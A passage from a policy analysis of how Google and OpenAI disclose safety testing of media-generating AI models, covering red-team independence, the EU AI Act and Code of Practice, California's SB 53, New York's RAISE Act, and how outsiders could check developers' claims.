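Naming the decision-maker matters because the people who test a model can find a problem and still have no power to delay its release. Google says a dedicated group outside the Veo 3 development team ran the "assurance evaluations" used in release decisions, kept its test data from the developers and gave them only broad findings. This makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but everyone involved could still work for Google.

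Developers' descriptions of their testers can make an internal team sound more independent than it is. In the Omni Flash card, Google DeepMind says specialists "outside of the model development team" did the human red-teaming, but they could work for Google DeepMind or for another company. For Images 2.0, OpenAI says only that it asked "a bioweapons expert", who could be an employee, a paid consultant or a government scientist.

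When the cards do identify outsiders, most of the work they describe concerns content or conversation. Testing whether a voice model will encourage self-harm is important, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. "Externally red-teamed" therefore isn't evidence about a capability threshold unless the developer says what the red-teamers were looking for.

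### What must developers publish in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models with significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

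The Commission's guidelines include media generators much more explicitly than the companies' own frameworks do. The Commission accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range of uses than language models, but reasons that they can still produce content varied enough to serve many different purposes.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these duties requires a public statement about biological or cyber thresholds.

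The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model has the high-impact abilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also add models below that level.

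Whether a generator is covered could depend on whether earlier training counts towards the limit. Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 10²⁴ to turn it into an image generator. The additional training is far below the limit, but the total is above it. Under the guidelines, later development by the same company generally counts as part of the original model's life, so the generator would probably be covered. A video model trained from scratch with 10²⁴ operations would be a general-purpose model but wouldn't be presumed to have systemic risk.

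Outsiders usually can't do this calculation. OpenAI and Google give no training compute in the cards for Veo 3, Sora 2, Images 2.0, Omni Flash, GPT-Live or Images 2.5.

The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including the results of the risk assessment and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter also calls for evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk, so a developer that tested only text would need to explain why images or speech didn't matter.

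The public sees much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator might therefore have a full assessment of a generator whose public card doesn't mention one.

The Code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The earlier model must normally have gone through the full process. The new one must not create materially different ways of causing severe harm, must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and must have no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

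These conditions are stricter than the reasoning Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Saying that a generator is "likely to perform similarly" to a language model doesn't show that it scores no higher or that pictures create no new risks. If the Code's safety chapter applied to the model, Google may have given regulators more evidence than it put in the model card.

### Do the California and New York laws cover media generators?

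California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's level for presuming systemic risk. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The law doesn't exclude image, voice or video models, and it requires developers to list the kinds of output a frontier model supports. But a generator that makes only video might not be general enough to qualify, and many generators probably required too little computing. The law is more likely to cover a generator built on a very large language model, because the law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model.

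SB 53 requires developers to publish more about covered models than the EU rules do. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A system card can serve as the report. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

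These large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A vague claim such as "no evidence" could create legal problems if the company had reason to know that readers would think it meant more than it did.

Companies can still remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a summary needn't include every score. Even if the law covered Images 2.5, OpenAI might therefore be able to describe its tests much as it did in the card.

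New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53 in which models and companies it covers, so a generator outside SB 53 will probably be outside the New York law too. A specialist company with less revenue and smaller models could release a very good image generator without having to publish a catastrophic-risk assessment in either state.

### What can an outsider check?

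Anyone can compare a developer's statements across documents. Readers who compare the technical report with the Veo 3 card can see that the heading of Google's weapons tests doesn't match the subjects listed. OpenAI made a smaller mistake in its Images 2.0 card. The analysis refers to "22% blocking at the generation layer", but the results show that 22% is the share of generated images that broke the rules. Readers can correct this because OpenAI published the numbers, but they can't find a similar mistake in the threshold tests for Images 2.5.

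Outsiders can also test the content safeguards by sending their own prompts, but if the system refuses, they can't tell whether the generator would have produced something harmful. A capability threshold test is even harder for them to repeat, because it requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse and questions that developers have good reason to keep secret.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using harmless questions. They could give Images 2.5 several hundred undergraduate science problems in the format OpenAI described, with drawn working and a final answer, and have a related language model answer the same problems in text. If the language model got 80% right and Images 2.5 got 60%, Images 2.5 would have scored three-quarters as high. This wouldn't show how either model performs on dangerous subjects. But if Images 2.5 did almost as well as the language model, readers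 would have reason to ask for the scores behind OpenAI's biological result.

Changes to the cards make checking harder. Google DeepMind says its cards "may be updated from time to time", and its index gives only one date for each card, which can be the date of the latest update. Omni Flash is listed under August, although the company first published the card in May. Someone who wants to know what the company claimed at launch needs an earlier copy. A short list of changes in each card would solve this.

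Developers could publish much more without making misuse easier, including who made the decision and the test details missing from the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards. If an exact score seemed too sensitive, they could say whether the score was less than half the threshold or close to it.

Outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's account. The check would be stronger if an independent group could test a version of the generator that doesn't refuse, write its own questions, and publish its conclusion without the developer's approval. SecureBio has done similar work on OpenAI's language models and said publicly what it hadn't tested. A biosecurity group could examine an image generator in much the same way, keeping the hazardous images private and publishing the number of prompts, the scoring rule and the overall finding.
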